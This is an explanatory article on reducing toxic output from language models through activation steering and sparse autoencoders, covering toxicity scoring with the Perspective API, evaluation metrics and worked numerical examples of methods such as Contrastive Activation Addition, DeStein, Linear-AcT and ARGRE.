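# Detoxification of language models by activation steering, sparse autoencoders and SASA

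## What is toxic output, and where inside a model can it be changed?

Detoxifying a language model means making it less likely to write toxic text, such as insults, threats and slurs, ideally without making its writing worse. A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The older way to detoxify one is to train it further on cleaner text. Activation steering, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and self-disciplined autoregressive sampling (SASA) leave the trained network unchanged and work with the numbers it computes between prompt and output. Activation steering adds a fixed direction, called the steering vector, to those numbers. An SAE rewrites the numbers as a sum of parts that are easier to interpret, so an engineer can turn down the toxic ones. SASA uses the numbers to estimate which next tokens lead toward toxic text and makes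 those tokens less likely, without editing the numbers themselves.

### What counts as toxic

Most of this research uses the definition of toxicity from the Perspective API, a free text-scoring service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, opened in 2017. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. The service also scores narrower attributes, including profanity, insult, threat and identity attack.

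*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) points out that Jigsaw defines each attribute in one sentence and never explains how the attributes relate to toxicity as a whole. Under the public definition, a toxic comment must be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, but the instructions to the human labellers accepted either one. The service also scores a text without information about its writer or intended reader, so reclaimed slurs tend to score high and hatred that relies on background knowledge tends to go undetected. A method that lowers this score has probably reduced swearing and open abuse, but it is much less clear whether it has reduced veiled hostility.

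A model can produce toxic text even from a harmless prompt. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, sentence openings that the Perspective API rated as harmless, and sampled 25 continuations of each. For 48 percent of the openings, at least one continuation was toxic. The likely source is the training text. In GPT-2's training corpus, 4.3 percent of documents scored as toxic, and at least 40,000 documents came from links on a single forum that Reddit had quarantined. A model trained to predict web text learns that abuse sometimes follows an opening quotation mark or the words "full of".

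Later models also produce toxic text. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025), who introduced SASA in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, measured the same rate at 19 percent for Llama-2-7b on harmless prompts. Llama-3.1-8b-Instruct, which Meta tuned to follow instructions, still wrote something toxic for 89 percent of prompts chosen to provoke toxic output.

### One token's path through the network

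Given the prompt "The man was full of", the model looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of 1,280 numbers in GPT-2 Large and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. The embedding is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to.

A layer makes two additions. First come its attention heads, parallel units that move information between tokens; through them the vector for "of" can pick up that the sentence concerns a man. Then comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each token's vector separately. Leaving out some rescaling, with h for the vector at one token:

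h ← h + attention(h and the vectors of earlier tokens)

h ← h + MLP(h)

The vector at any layer is the token's hidden state, or activation. Editing it is possible because layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, so a direction inserted after layer 10 is still part of the sum when layer 11 and all later layers compute on it.

After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state at the last token into one number per vocabulary entry, the logits. Ko and colleagues write this step as logits = Wᵀg, where g is the final hidden state and W holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token gets a high logit when g points its way. The softmax function then converts logits z into probabilities:

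pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. Suppose there are only three possible tokens: "energy" with a logit of 3, "himself" with 2 and a swearword with 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 71, 26 and 3.5 percent. At T = 0.1 the probability of "energy" is more than 99.99 percent, so the output hardly varies. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. At T = 1 and p = 0.9, it drops the swearword because the first two tokens together have a probability of about 96 percent. The model draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next.

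A method can intervene at any stage of this path. Strictly, an intervention point is the layer, component and token position at which a method reads or edits a hidden state, but the table also includes the stages before and after such points.

| Place on the path | What a method can do there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, before any prompt arrives | Train the network further | Fine-tuning on non-toxic text |
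| Input embeddings | Shift the prompt's vectors | TIDE |
| Output of an attention head or MLP | Change it before it joins the residual stream | Steering selected heads |
| Residual stream between two layers | Add a steering vector, or suppress toxic SAE features | Activation and SAE steering |
| Final hidden state | Read it with a toxicity classifier | SASA, first half |
| Logits and probabilities | Make some tokens likelier and others less likely | Word filters; SASA, second half |

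### Three groups of methods

Researchers usually sort detoxification methods by what they change: the weights, the choice of token, or the hidden states.

Changing a model's weights requires more training. Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's training on the non-toxic part of a collection of about 150,000 web documents. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Both methods need data and computing power, and must be repeated for each new model. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), a study of SAE steering, also objects that such training often hides the behaviour without removing it, so that clever prompts or a little further training bring it back.

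Methods that change the choice of token leave the network unchanged and adjust its output probabilities. The crudest is a word filter, which sets the probability of listed swearwords to zero. In Gehman and colleagues' test, this reduced the share of harmless prompts with at least one toxic continuation only from 48 to 43 percent, since a text can be abusive without any listed word. DExperts uses two extra language models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text, and favours tokens to which the second gives a higher probability than the first. Reward-augmented decoding (RAD) scores each candidate token with a separate model. SASA adjusts probabilities in much the same way as RAD, but computes its scores from the hidden state of the model generating the text.

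The last group, which includes steering vectors and SAE steering, edits hidden states while the model runs. Goyal and colleagues, for instance, change the residual stream as it leaves one layer and pass the result to the next.

Some methods are hard to classify by where they intervene. Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM) alters hidden states using a classifier's gradients, yet Gehman and colleagues classify it as a decoding method, a term that usually refers to choosing tokens. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) discusses SASA under both decoding and latent-space steering. The paper's own method, TIDE, edits the prompt's embeddings before the first layer runs. It tries small random shifts, measures the toxicity of the resulting continuations, and moves the embeddings in the direction that lowers the score. The shifted vectors still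 decode to the original words, so the prompt looks unchanged to a reader. It makes sense to classify SASA by what it alters, which is only token probabilities.

### Prompts, scorers and metrics

The standard set of prompts is RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues built from English web text. They sampled 25,000 sentences from each of four bands of toxicity score, because a random sample of web text would contain few toxic sentences. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half as the prompt. This should give 100,000 prompts, but TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 99,442 in the release.

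In the original study, Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led all five unmodified models to produce highly toxic text. Later papers, including those by Goyal and colleagues and by Saglam and Kalogerias, use a "challenging" subset of 1,199 prompts. Modern models often produce little toxic text on the rest of the dataset, so a detoxification method has little toxicity to reduce there.

An automatic scorer, usually Jigsaw's Perspective API, then rates each continuation from 0 to 1, and by convention anything above 0.5 counts as toxic. Gehman and colleagues compared the API's scores with their own reading and found 88 percent agreement on 100 web documents and 80 percent on 100 GPT-2 outputs. They also read the score as a probability that a text is toxic, since Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a half-toxic,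 half-harmless sample that resembles no real body of text, so one cannot infer from a score of 0.7 how many readers would object. The API's biases are better documented. For example, in Jigsaw's own early tests the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

Goyal and colleagues use Detoxify, an open-source classifier that anyone can rerun, for their main results. Its training data came from three public competition datasets released by Jigsaw, which also runs the Perspective API, so agreement between Detoxify and Perspective is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated classifiers. SASA has a related weakness, since Ko and colleagues fitted its classifier to one of Jigsaw's datasets and then scored the output with Perspective.

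Two numbers summarise the scores. Average maximum toxicity takes the worst continuation of each prompt and averages those worst scores over all prompts. The toxic rate is the share of prompts with at least one continuation above 0.5. Here are three invented prompts with four continuations each:

| Prompt | Toxicity scores | Maximum | Any above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.20, 0.62, 0.05 | 0.62 | Yes |
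| B | 0.08, 0.27, 0.12, 0.22 | 0.27 | No |
| C | 0.91, 0.85, 0.77, 0.40 | 0.91 | Yes |

The average maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.27 + 0.91) / 3 = 0.60, and the toxic rate is 2/3, or 0.67. Suppose a method lowers A's worst score from 0.62 to 0.49 and changes nothing else. The toxic rate would halve to 0.33, but the average maximum would fall only to 0.56, so it is useful to look at both.

Both numbers also grow with the number of continuations, because each extra draw is another chance of a toxic one. If every continuation had an independent 5 percent chance of being toxic, the toxic rate would be 14 percent with three draws and 72 percent with 25. Temperature also affects both numbers. Saglam and Kalogerias ran the same unmodified GPT-2 Large on the same 1,199 prompts, and its average maximum toxicity was 0.591 with three continuations at temperature 0.1 and 0.912 with 25 at temperature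 1.0. Goyal and colleagues generate at temperature 0, where a repeat run gives the same text, so their averages don't involve a maximum over several different continuations. Figures from these different set-ups can't be compared directly.

A model can get a low toxicity score by producing gibberish, so papers also report fluency. The common measure is perplexity, which is lower when a second, usually larger, language model assigns higher probability to the continuation. If that model gave every token a probability of one in five, the perplexity would be 5. Lower perplexity roughly means more fluent text, though repetitive text can also score low. The score also depends on which model computes it. When Saglam and Kalogerias scored each model's text with a larger model from the same family, Llama 3.1-8B had lower perplexity than Qwen3-4B (3.54 against 4.28). When they used a single Qwen model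 to score both, Qwen3-4B had the lower perplexity (4.09 against 4.46).

Goyal and colleagues don't use perplexity for these prompts because, they argue, provocative text itself raises it. They instead use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to grade each continuation 0 (incoherent), 1 (partly incoherent) or 2 (coherent). Repeated gradings agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement), but a three-point scale will miss small losses of quality.

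### A scorer that changed, and is about to close

Jigsaw retrained the Perspective API from time to time, did not announce every update, and gave users no way to call an older version. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46 percent (the paper's text says 49). Some of the new scores were clear improvements. For example, the score for a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01.

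Tables often mix old and new scores, which makes methods hard to compare. Rescoring identical text lowered the average maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a detoxification method whose results were only months old, from 33.2 to 23.6 percent. A paper that scored a new method in 2023 and copied UDDIA's older figure would have overstated the new method's advantage by almost ten points. No single correction factor would fix the old scores, because they didn't all shift by the same proportion. On HELM, a public leaderboard of language models, rescoring the stored outputs moved one OpenAI model from 35th place to 23rd.

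Ko and colleagues take most of their baseline figures for harmless prompts from the RAD paper and warn that these may reflect other versions of the service. Saglam and Kalogerias reran and rescored every baseline, so comparisons within their tables are safer than comparisons across papers.

Researchers will soon be unable to rescore text with the Perspective API. It still runs as of early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets its last day at December 31, 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February and offers no help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have archived the API's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. The archive is a fixed reference for existing text, but it cannot score new model continuations. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated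 classifiers with downloadable weights.

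## How does a steering vector reduce toxicity?

A steering vector for detoxification points from toxic text toward non-toxic text. In the simplest version, engineers compute it once from example texts and add it to the model's hidden state during generation.

### Computing and adding the vector

The raw material is a set of toxic texts and a set of non-toxic ones, ideally in pairs that differ in little else, such as "Only an idiot would believe that" and "I don't think that's right". An engineer runs each text through the model and records the hidden state at one layer. Most methods record it at the last token, because attention has by then carried information there from all the earlier ones. With n texts of each kind, and h(x) for the recorded hidden state of text x:

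μ_tox = (1/n) Σ h(toxic text)

μ_non = (1/n) Σ h(non-toxic text)

v = μ_non − μ_tox

During generation, the program adds a scaled copy of v to the hidden state h at the same layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here α is the steering strength. Some papers define v in the opposite direction and subtract it, which comes to the same thing.

A hidden state encodes topic, grammar and other features as well as toxicity. Subtracting the means removes what the two groups have in common on average, but keeps every systematic difference between them, including those unrelated to toxicity. If all the toxic texts came from forums and all the non-toxic ones from an encyclopaedia, v would partly encode formality, and the steered model would also sound more like an encyclopaedia. Paired texts reduce this problem because the texts in each pair share a topic and, ideally, a style.

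### A worked example

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the toxic texts have the mean (2, 1, 0) and the non-toxic texts the mean (0, 1, 0). Then

v = (0, 1, 0) − (2, 1, 0) = (−2, 0, 0)

The second number is 1 in both means, so it cancels. Only the first number distinguishes the groups.

Now the model is about to choose a word, and its hidden state is (1.5, 0.4, −0.2). To keep things small, let the vocabulary consist of an insult with the output vector (1, 0, 0) and a neutral word with the output vector (−0.2, 1, 0). The dot product of each output vector with the hidden state gives the insult a logit of 1.5 and the neutral word one of −0.2 × 1.5 + 0.4 = 0.1. At temperature 1, the softmax gives the insult a probability of e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + e^0.1) = 0.80. Steering changes this as follows:

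| Strength α | Hidden state after steering | Insult's logit | Neutral word's logit | Probability of the insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.5, 0.4, −0.2) | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.4, −0.2) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 1 | (−0.5, 0.4, −0.2) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.27 |

With only two possible words, their probabilities depend only on the gap between their logits. Each unit of strength lowers the insult's logit by 2 and raises the neutral word's by 0.4, so the gap shrinks by 2.4 and eventually reverses. No finite strength makes the insult impossible, and at a strength of 2 it would still have a probability of about 3 percent.

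The example also shows a weakness of a fixed vector, which is that it moves every hidden state by the same distance, whether or not the model was about to write something toxic. The average non-toxic text has a 0 in the first position. The example's hidden state would reach 0 at a strength of 0.75, but at a strength of 1 it overshoots to −0.5. At that same strength, a hidden state that started at 0, and so needed no correction, would end up at −2.

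The example is simpler than most real uses because it edits the final hidden state. Adding αv there changes each word's logit by the same amount in every context, so steering works like a word filter that penalizes some words more than others. Most methods edit earlier layers. The remaining layers then process the edited state together with the rest of the sentence, so the same vector can make a word less likely in one context and hardly affect it in another.

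### The assumption that toxicity is a direction

Subtracting two means yields a vector for any two sets of texts, but the vector is useful only if toxic and non-toxic hidden states differ in roughly the same direction from one text to the next. This condition is a case of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a concept as a direction in its hidden-state space. In word vectors, for example, the step from "king" to "queen" points in roughly the same direction as other steps from male to female words.

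For toxicity, the hypothesis holds in some parts of a network and fails in others. In *DESTEIN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 Large. The probe for the sixth head of layer 23 separated toxic from non-toxic texts well, but the one for the seventh head of layer 12 did barely better than guessing, so a mean difference from that head would be mostly noise.

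The direction also seems hard to remove. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which linear probes still detected harmful directions in models after preference training had made their output less toxic. This is good evidence that toxicity can be read from hidden states, but a model might not use the direction a probe finds. To test whether the direction affects the output, one has to move the hidden state along it and examine the resulting text.

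*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), a review that compares steering with fine-tuning and prompting, argues that approximate linearity is enough for steering. Steering needs places in the network where adding a vector has a predictable effect, but the linearity hypothesis can be false elsewhere.

In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of steering in a single, fixed step. They tested steering on AxBench, a benchmark in which a model has to include a given concept in its answer while staying fluent and following instructions. On Gemma-2-2B, difference-in-means steering scored 0.18 out of 2, compared with 0.73 for a prompt that asked for the concept. Their own method, which moves the hidden state in three small steps and recomputes the direction at each, scored 1.03. They did not test detoxification, though, and making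 one broad kind of text rarer may be easier than including a specific concept in an answer.

### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) showed that a steering vector can be computed from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The method, Activation Addition, pads the shorter prompt so that both have the same number of tokens, records the hidden states of both at one layer, subtracts one set from the other, and adds the scaled difference near the start of the user's prompt. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, GPT-2 XL continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. A vector for weddings, added at the best layer, raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2 percent to more than 90 percent.

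The effect on toxicity was much smaller. On random samples of 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, Activation Addition lowered the average Perspective score from 0.134 to 0.112 for OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, and from 0.114 to 0.108 for Llama-3-8B. A single pair of prompts poorly represents a concept as broad as toxicity, because the difference between their activations also reflects every other way the two prompts differ.

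Contrastive Activation Addition uses hundreds of pairs instead of one. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) builds each pair from a multiple-choice question with two answers. Both texts contain the question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other ends with the letter of the other answer. The method records the hidden state at the letter, averages the differences over all pairs, and adds the result at every token after the user's prompt. This is the difference-in-means formula given above, because the mean of the pairwise differences equals the difference of the means.

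The design keeps the two texts in each pair almost identical, but the hidden states always encode whether the letter was A or B. Averaging cancels this difference only if each letter stands for the behaviour about equally often.

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours, not including toxicity, and the results varied a lot across them. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it. A well-defined procedure for finding a vector therefore doesn't guarantee that the vector will work on a new behaviour, so toxicity had to be tested separately.

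*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) tests several steering methods on prompts known to provoke toxic text and counts the continuations that a classifier labels toxic. Llama-3-8B wrote 5.8 percent toxic continuations without steering, 5.6 percent with Activation Addition and 1.4 percent with a difference in means over hundreds of sentences. Averaging over many sentences probably explains much of the gap between the two methods, but perhaps not all of it, because they also differed in which tokens' activations they recorded and in how they fitted successive layers.

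### Toxification Reversal

*Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) computes a new steering vector for every token, whereas the methods described so far compute a vector once and reuse it. A model writes more toxic text after a prefix such as "The following text is toxic". The method measures the shift toward toxicity that such a prefix causes and applies it in reverse.

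For each new token, the model runs twice. The first run processes two copies of the text so far, one after a toxic prefix and one after a polite prefix. At the last token, the method records the output v of every attention head in both copies and takes the difference:

Δ = v(toxic prefix) − v(polite prefix)

The second run processes the original text without a prefix and subtracts a multiple of Δ from each head's output at the last token. The method doesn't change the outputs at earlier tokens because that could make the continuation drift away from the prompt.

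Two factors decide how much to subtract:

v′ = v − λ_norm^0.4 · λ_sim^0.6 · Δ

λ_norm = 1 + ‖Δ‖

λ_sim = 1 + max(0, cos(v, p))

‖Δ‖ is the length of the difference, and p is the head's output at the end of the toxic prefix. λ_norm is large for heads whose output depends strongly on the choice of prefix, and λ_sim is large when the head's current output resembles p. For a head with ‖Δ‖ = 3 and a cosine of 0.5, the multiplier is 4^0.4 × 1.5^0.6, or about 2.2. For a head with ‖Δ‖ = 0.1 and a negative cosine, it is about 1.04. The multiplier never falls below 1, so the method subtracts at least the full Δ from every head's output, but Δ is tiny for heads whose output hardly changes with the prefix.

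Finally, the method rescales the edited outputs so that the combined vector from a layer's heads has the same length as before. The edit can then change only the vector's direction, which keeps it closer to what the next part of the network normally receives.

On GPT-2 Large with 25 continuations per prompt, Toxification Reversal lowered the toxic rate from 38 to 18 percent for harmless prompts and from 84 to 63 percent for toxic prompts. Leong and colleagues scored the text with a classifier they had trained on other parts of RealToxicityPrompts, so these figures are not comparable with Perspective scores.

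The method needs no training or example texts, but it needs the extra run for every token and depends on how the prefix affects the model. If the words "The following text is toxic" had little effect on a model, Δ would contain little information about toxicity.

### DeStein

DeStein, the method of Li and colleagues, returns to a vector computed in advance, but takes more care over the texts. Saglam and Kalogerias group it with Toxification Reversal under latent-space steering, and both methods edit attention heads. (Li and colleagues call Toxification Reversal "Self-Detoxify" in their comparisons.)

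The example texts come from the model that needs detoxifying. For GPT-2 Large, Li and colleagues sampled 10,000 texts without a prompt, scored them with the Perspective API and kept the 500 most toxic. They asked GPT-4 to rewrite each one politely while keeping its meaning. They kept only pairs in which both texts were about equally likely, since otherwise the difference between them might encode fluency instead of toxicity. They also put a toxic or non-toxic cue before each text, much like the prefixes in Toxification Reversal.

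For each attention head, the steering vector z is the mean difference between the non-toxic and toxic members of the pairs. During generation the head's output h becomes

h′ = h + α_prob · α_contr · z

The strength α_contr is the same for all heads (0.38 for GPT-2 Large). Each head's weight α_prob is its probe's accuracy on held-out texts, so heads that better separate toxic from non-toxic text get a stronger edit.

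Editing heads is closely related to adding a vector to the residual stream. A layer joins its heads' outputs into one long vector, multiplies that by a fixed matrix, and adds the product to the stream. Adding a constant to each head's output therefore adds a constant vector to the stream as well. Working with heads mainly allows a separate weight for each one. Other methods search for the best few heads or layers to edit.

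On GPT-2 Large, DeStein lowered the average maximum toxicity from 0.557 to 0.203. To find out which parts of the method mattered, Li and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested each version on 100 prompts:

| Version of DeStein | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.203 | 4% |
| Same weight for every head | 0.207 | 4% |
| The model's own texts, but not in pairs | 0.216 | 7% |
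| Pairs from ParaDetox, an existing dataset | 0.327 | 19% |

The weights from the probes made almost no difference, probably because they can vary only by a factor of about two under the formula. A probe that only guesses is right half the time, so a useless head still gets a weight of about 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

The source of the texts mattered far more. Toxic sentences written by people may contain kinds of abuse that GPT-2 Large rarely produces. The model's own most toxic outputs show what its hidden states look like when it writes toxic text. With only 100 prompts, small gaps in the table could be due to chance, but the gap between 0.203 and 0.327 is large.

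### Linear-AcT: rescaling as well as shifting

DeStein still adds the same vector to every hidden state. Rodríguez and colleagues object that a constant shift doesn't change the spread of the values. If toxic texts vary more than non-toxic ones along some dimension, the shift corrects their average but leaves many individual values outside the normal range for non-toxic text. They found that the spreads did differ in Gemma-2-2B.

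Their method, Linear-AcT (linear activation transport), treats each number in the hidden state separately. It collects the values of that number on toxic and non-toxic sentences, averaged over the tokens of each sentence, and sorts both lists. It pairs the smallest toxic value with the smallest non-toxic value, the next smallest with the next smallest, and so on. Then it fits a straight line f(h) = ωh + β through the pairs by least squares. With a for the sorted toxic values, b for the sorted non-toxic values and m for their means:

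ω = Σ (aᵢ − m_a)(bᵢ − m_b) / Σ (aᵢ − m_a)²

β = m_b − ω m_a

(The paper prints the squares of b in the denominator of ω, but minimising the error it states gives the squares of a.) During generation, each number h becomes

h′ = h + λ(f(h) − h)

At λ = 0 the number doesn't change, and at λ = 1 it becomes f(h). If ω is 1, f(h) − h is the difference between the means, and the formula reduces to ordinary steering.

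Suppose the first number in the worked example was 1, 2 and 3 on three toxic texts and −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on three non-toxic ones. The means are 2 and 0, as before. Linear-AcT fits a line with ω = 0.5 and β = −1, which moves our hidden state's first number from 1.5 to 0.5 × 1.5 − 1 = −0.25. The fixed vector at full strength moved it to −0.5. More importantly, the fixed vector moves the toxic values 1 and 3 to −1 and 1, both outside the non-toxic range, while Linear-AcT moves them to −0.5 and 0.5. If the other two numbers stay as they are, the insult's probability falls to 0.33 with Linear-AcT and 0.27 with the fixed vector, so the smaller change also removes slightly less toxicity.

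Linear-AcT edits a value only if it lies within the range seen in the toxic examples, because a line fitted to a few hundred sentences is unreliable outside that range. As a result, the most extreme values get no correction. The method also fits the layers in order, running the texts again with each layer's edits switched on before fitting the next. Otherwise, the later layers' lines would correct for toxicity that earlier edits had already removed.

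The rescaling made no measurable difference to toxicity. On Gemma-2-2B, Linear-AcT reduced toxic continuations from 4.17 to 0.56 percent, and a plain shift fitted by the same procedure reduced them to 0.54 percent. On Llama-3-8B, the rates were 1.35 percent with Linear-AcT and 1.38 percent with the plain shift. The rescaling did help when Rodríguez and colleagues steered a model to write about a chosen concept. Linear-AcT worked best at λ ≈ 1 in that task, as its theory predicts, whereas the plain shift needed λ ≈ 2.5. The practical benefit of rescaling is therefore a strength setting with a natural maximum, but the toxicity tests did not show this benefit, since both versions worked best at 1.

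### ARGRE: letting a reward model set the strength

Linear-AcT adapts the edit to each number in the hidden state, but it does not estimate how toxic the current text is. Autoregressive reward-guided representation editing (ARGRE) adds this estimate. In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Autoregressive Reward Guided Representation Editing*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a small network, the reward model, to score each token's final-layer hidden state. A higher score, or reward, means the text is less toxic.

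Pairs of toxic and non-toxic responses supply the training data, but they show the reward model only the two extremes. ARGRE fills in the middle. It takes the difference between the hidden states of each pair at the last token and extracts the main direction d from all these differences with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the line along which data vary most. Then it creates seven intermediate hidden states for each pair by starting at the non-toxic one and moving along d in equal steps:

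h_k = h_non + (k/8) · [d · (h_tox − h_non)] · d,  for k = 1, …, 7

The reward model learns to give each state in this sequence a higher reward than its more toxic neighbour, so one labelled pair becomes eight training comparisons.

While the language model writes, ARGRE compares the reward r(h) of the current hidden state with r̄, the average reward of non-toxic text, and moves the state along d by the shortfall:

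h′ = h + max(0, r̄ − r(h)) · d

In the worked example, d would be (−1, 0, 0). If r̄ were 0.6 and the current hidden state had a reward of −0.4, the shortfall would be 1. The edit would lower the hidden state's first number from 1.5 to 0.5 and the insult's probability from 0.80 to 0.55. A hidden state with a reward of 0.7 would not be edited, which avoids the unnecessary change that a fixed vector makes to harmless text.

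ARGRE then makes five small adjustments, each in the direction that raises the reward fastest from the current position. These adjustments can move off the line along d, so the full method is not strictly linear.

The straight step accounts for most of the reduction in toxicity. On provocative prompts, LLaMA-7B's average score from the Detoxify classifier, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 43.3 to 19.5 with the step along d alone, and to 18.1 with the five adjustments added. The intermediate states contributed more than the adjustments, since the complete method reached only about 26.6 without those states. They also reduce the need for labels. With 100 labelled pairs instead of 2,000, the score was 22.2. For toxicity, at least, these results support using a single direction with a variable strength rather than a more complicated path.

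The direction still depends on the texts used to find it. Xiao and colleagues used non-toxic passages from Wikipedia and toxic counterparts that a language model wrote under PPLM's control, so the direction may partly reflect the difference between encyclopaedic and machine-written prose. Because ARGRE edits the final layer, a step along d raises and lowers the scores of the same words in every context, apart from any final rescaling, and the reward model affects only the size of these changes.

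## How do sparse autoencoders find and suppress toxic features?

A steering vector computed from toxic and non-toxic texts also captures every other difference between them, such as the encyclopaedic tone that may have affected ARGRE's direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) first learns from ordinary text to represent each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. An engineer then finds the dictionary entries, called features, that respond to toxic text and suppresses only those.

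### Why one direction can mix several concepts

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) connects this property to the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network encodes more features than it has neurons by representing the features as overlapping directions.

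Two dimensions are enough to show the problem. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, but the model has to encode three concepts: toxicity (t), medicine (m) and sport (s). Three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular, so the most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart:

t = (1, 0),  m = (−0.5, 0.87),  s = (−0.5, −0.87)

Subtracting 2t from a hidden state lowers its dot product with t by 2 but raises those with m and s by 1 each. Even a perfect toxicity vector would therefore make the text slightly more about medicine and sport. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the overlaps can be smaller, but they also encode far more concepts.

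Overlap also makes hidden states harder to read. The hidden state (0.5, 0.87) equals t + m, which might represent an insult aimed at a doctor. It also equals 2t + 2m + s, because equal amounts of all three directions cancel out. One way to choose between such sums, based on the same principle as SAE training, is to prefer the one with the fewest and smallest parts, here t + m.

### The encoder, the decoder and the sparsity constraint

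An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes an activation for every feature from the hidden state h, and the decoder rebuilds the hidden state from those activations:

a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here a is the list of activations, ĥ is the reconstruction, and the two b terms are learned constants. Each column of W_dec is one feature's decoder vector d, so the second equation is a weighted sum of directions: ĥ = b_dec + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

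In the simplest SAEs, σ is the ReLU function, max(0, z), which turns negative values into zero. A feature can then be absent or present to some degree, but never negative. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activations:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ a_f

The penalty, known as an L1 penalty, makes the SAE sparse. In the example above, the penalty is 2λ for t + m and 5λ for 2t + 2m + s, although both reconstruct the hidden state perfectly. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Top-K SAEs have no such penalty and keep only the K largest activations.

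ReLU lets every small positive value through, and the L1 penalty shrinks strong activations along with weak ones. The JumpReLU variant instead learns a threshold θ, below which an activation counts as zero. *LangFIR* (2026), a study of steering a model's output language, gives the formula:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.2 becomes 0 and a value of 3 stays 3. ReLU would keep both.

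For each feature, a trained SAE has an encoder that detects it and a decoder vector that an engineer can subtract from the model's activations. The features are still imperfect, but Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues found in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* that they separated concepts better than the underlying models' own neurons. The training loss doesn't refer to toxicity, so an SAE may not contain a clean toxicity feature, and someone has to search for the closest match.

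### Finding the toxic features

Goyal and colleagues ran this search on two small models using publicly available SAEs. The SAEs for GPT-2 Small use ReLU and have about 25,000 features per layer. Those for Google's Gemma-2-2B come from the Gemma Scope collection, use JumpReLU, and have about 16,000 features in the main experiments. The study used layers 5 and 10 of GPT-2 Small and layers 10 and 20 of Gemma, which gave it one layer near the middle of each model and one nearer the end.

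To find toxic features, Goyal and colleagues passed a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory words through the model and the SAE. For each layer, they made one list of the five features with the strongest activations and another of the ten features that were active on the most tokens. They then looked up each feature on Neuronpedia, a public website with machine-written explanations of SAE features, and discarded the irrelevant ones, which left between three and eight features in each list.

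The frequency list gave better results at layer 10 of Gemma, where its best feature lowered average toxicity to about 0.11 at the highest strength, compared with 0.32 for the best feature from the activation list. A feature that responds strongly to one swearword may be too narrow, whereas a feature active on many of the words has to cover something they share. At layer 20, the two lists did about equally well.

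A list of swearwords is also a narrow test because it would barely activate a feature for veiled hostility. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their search may miss toxicity that depends on context.

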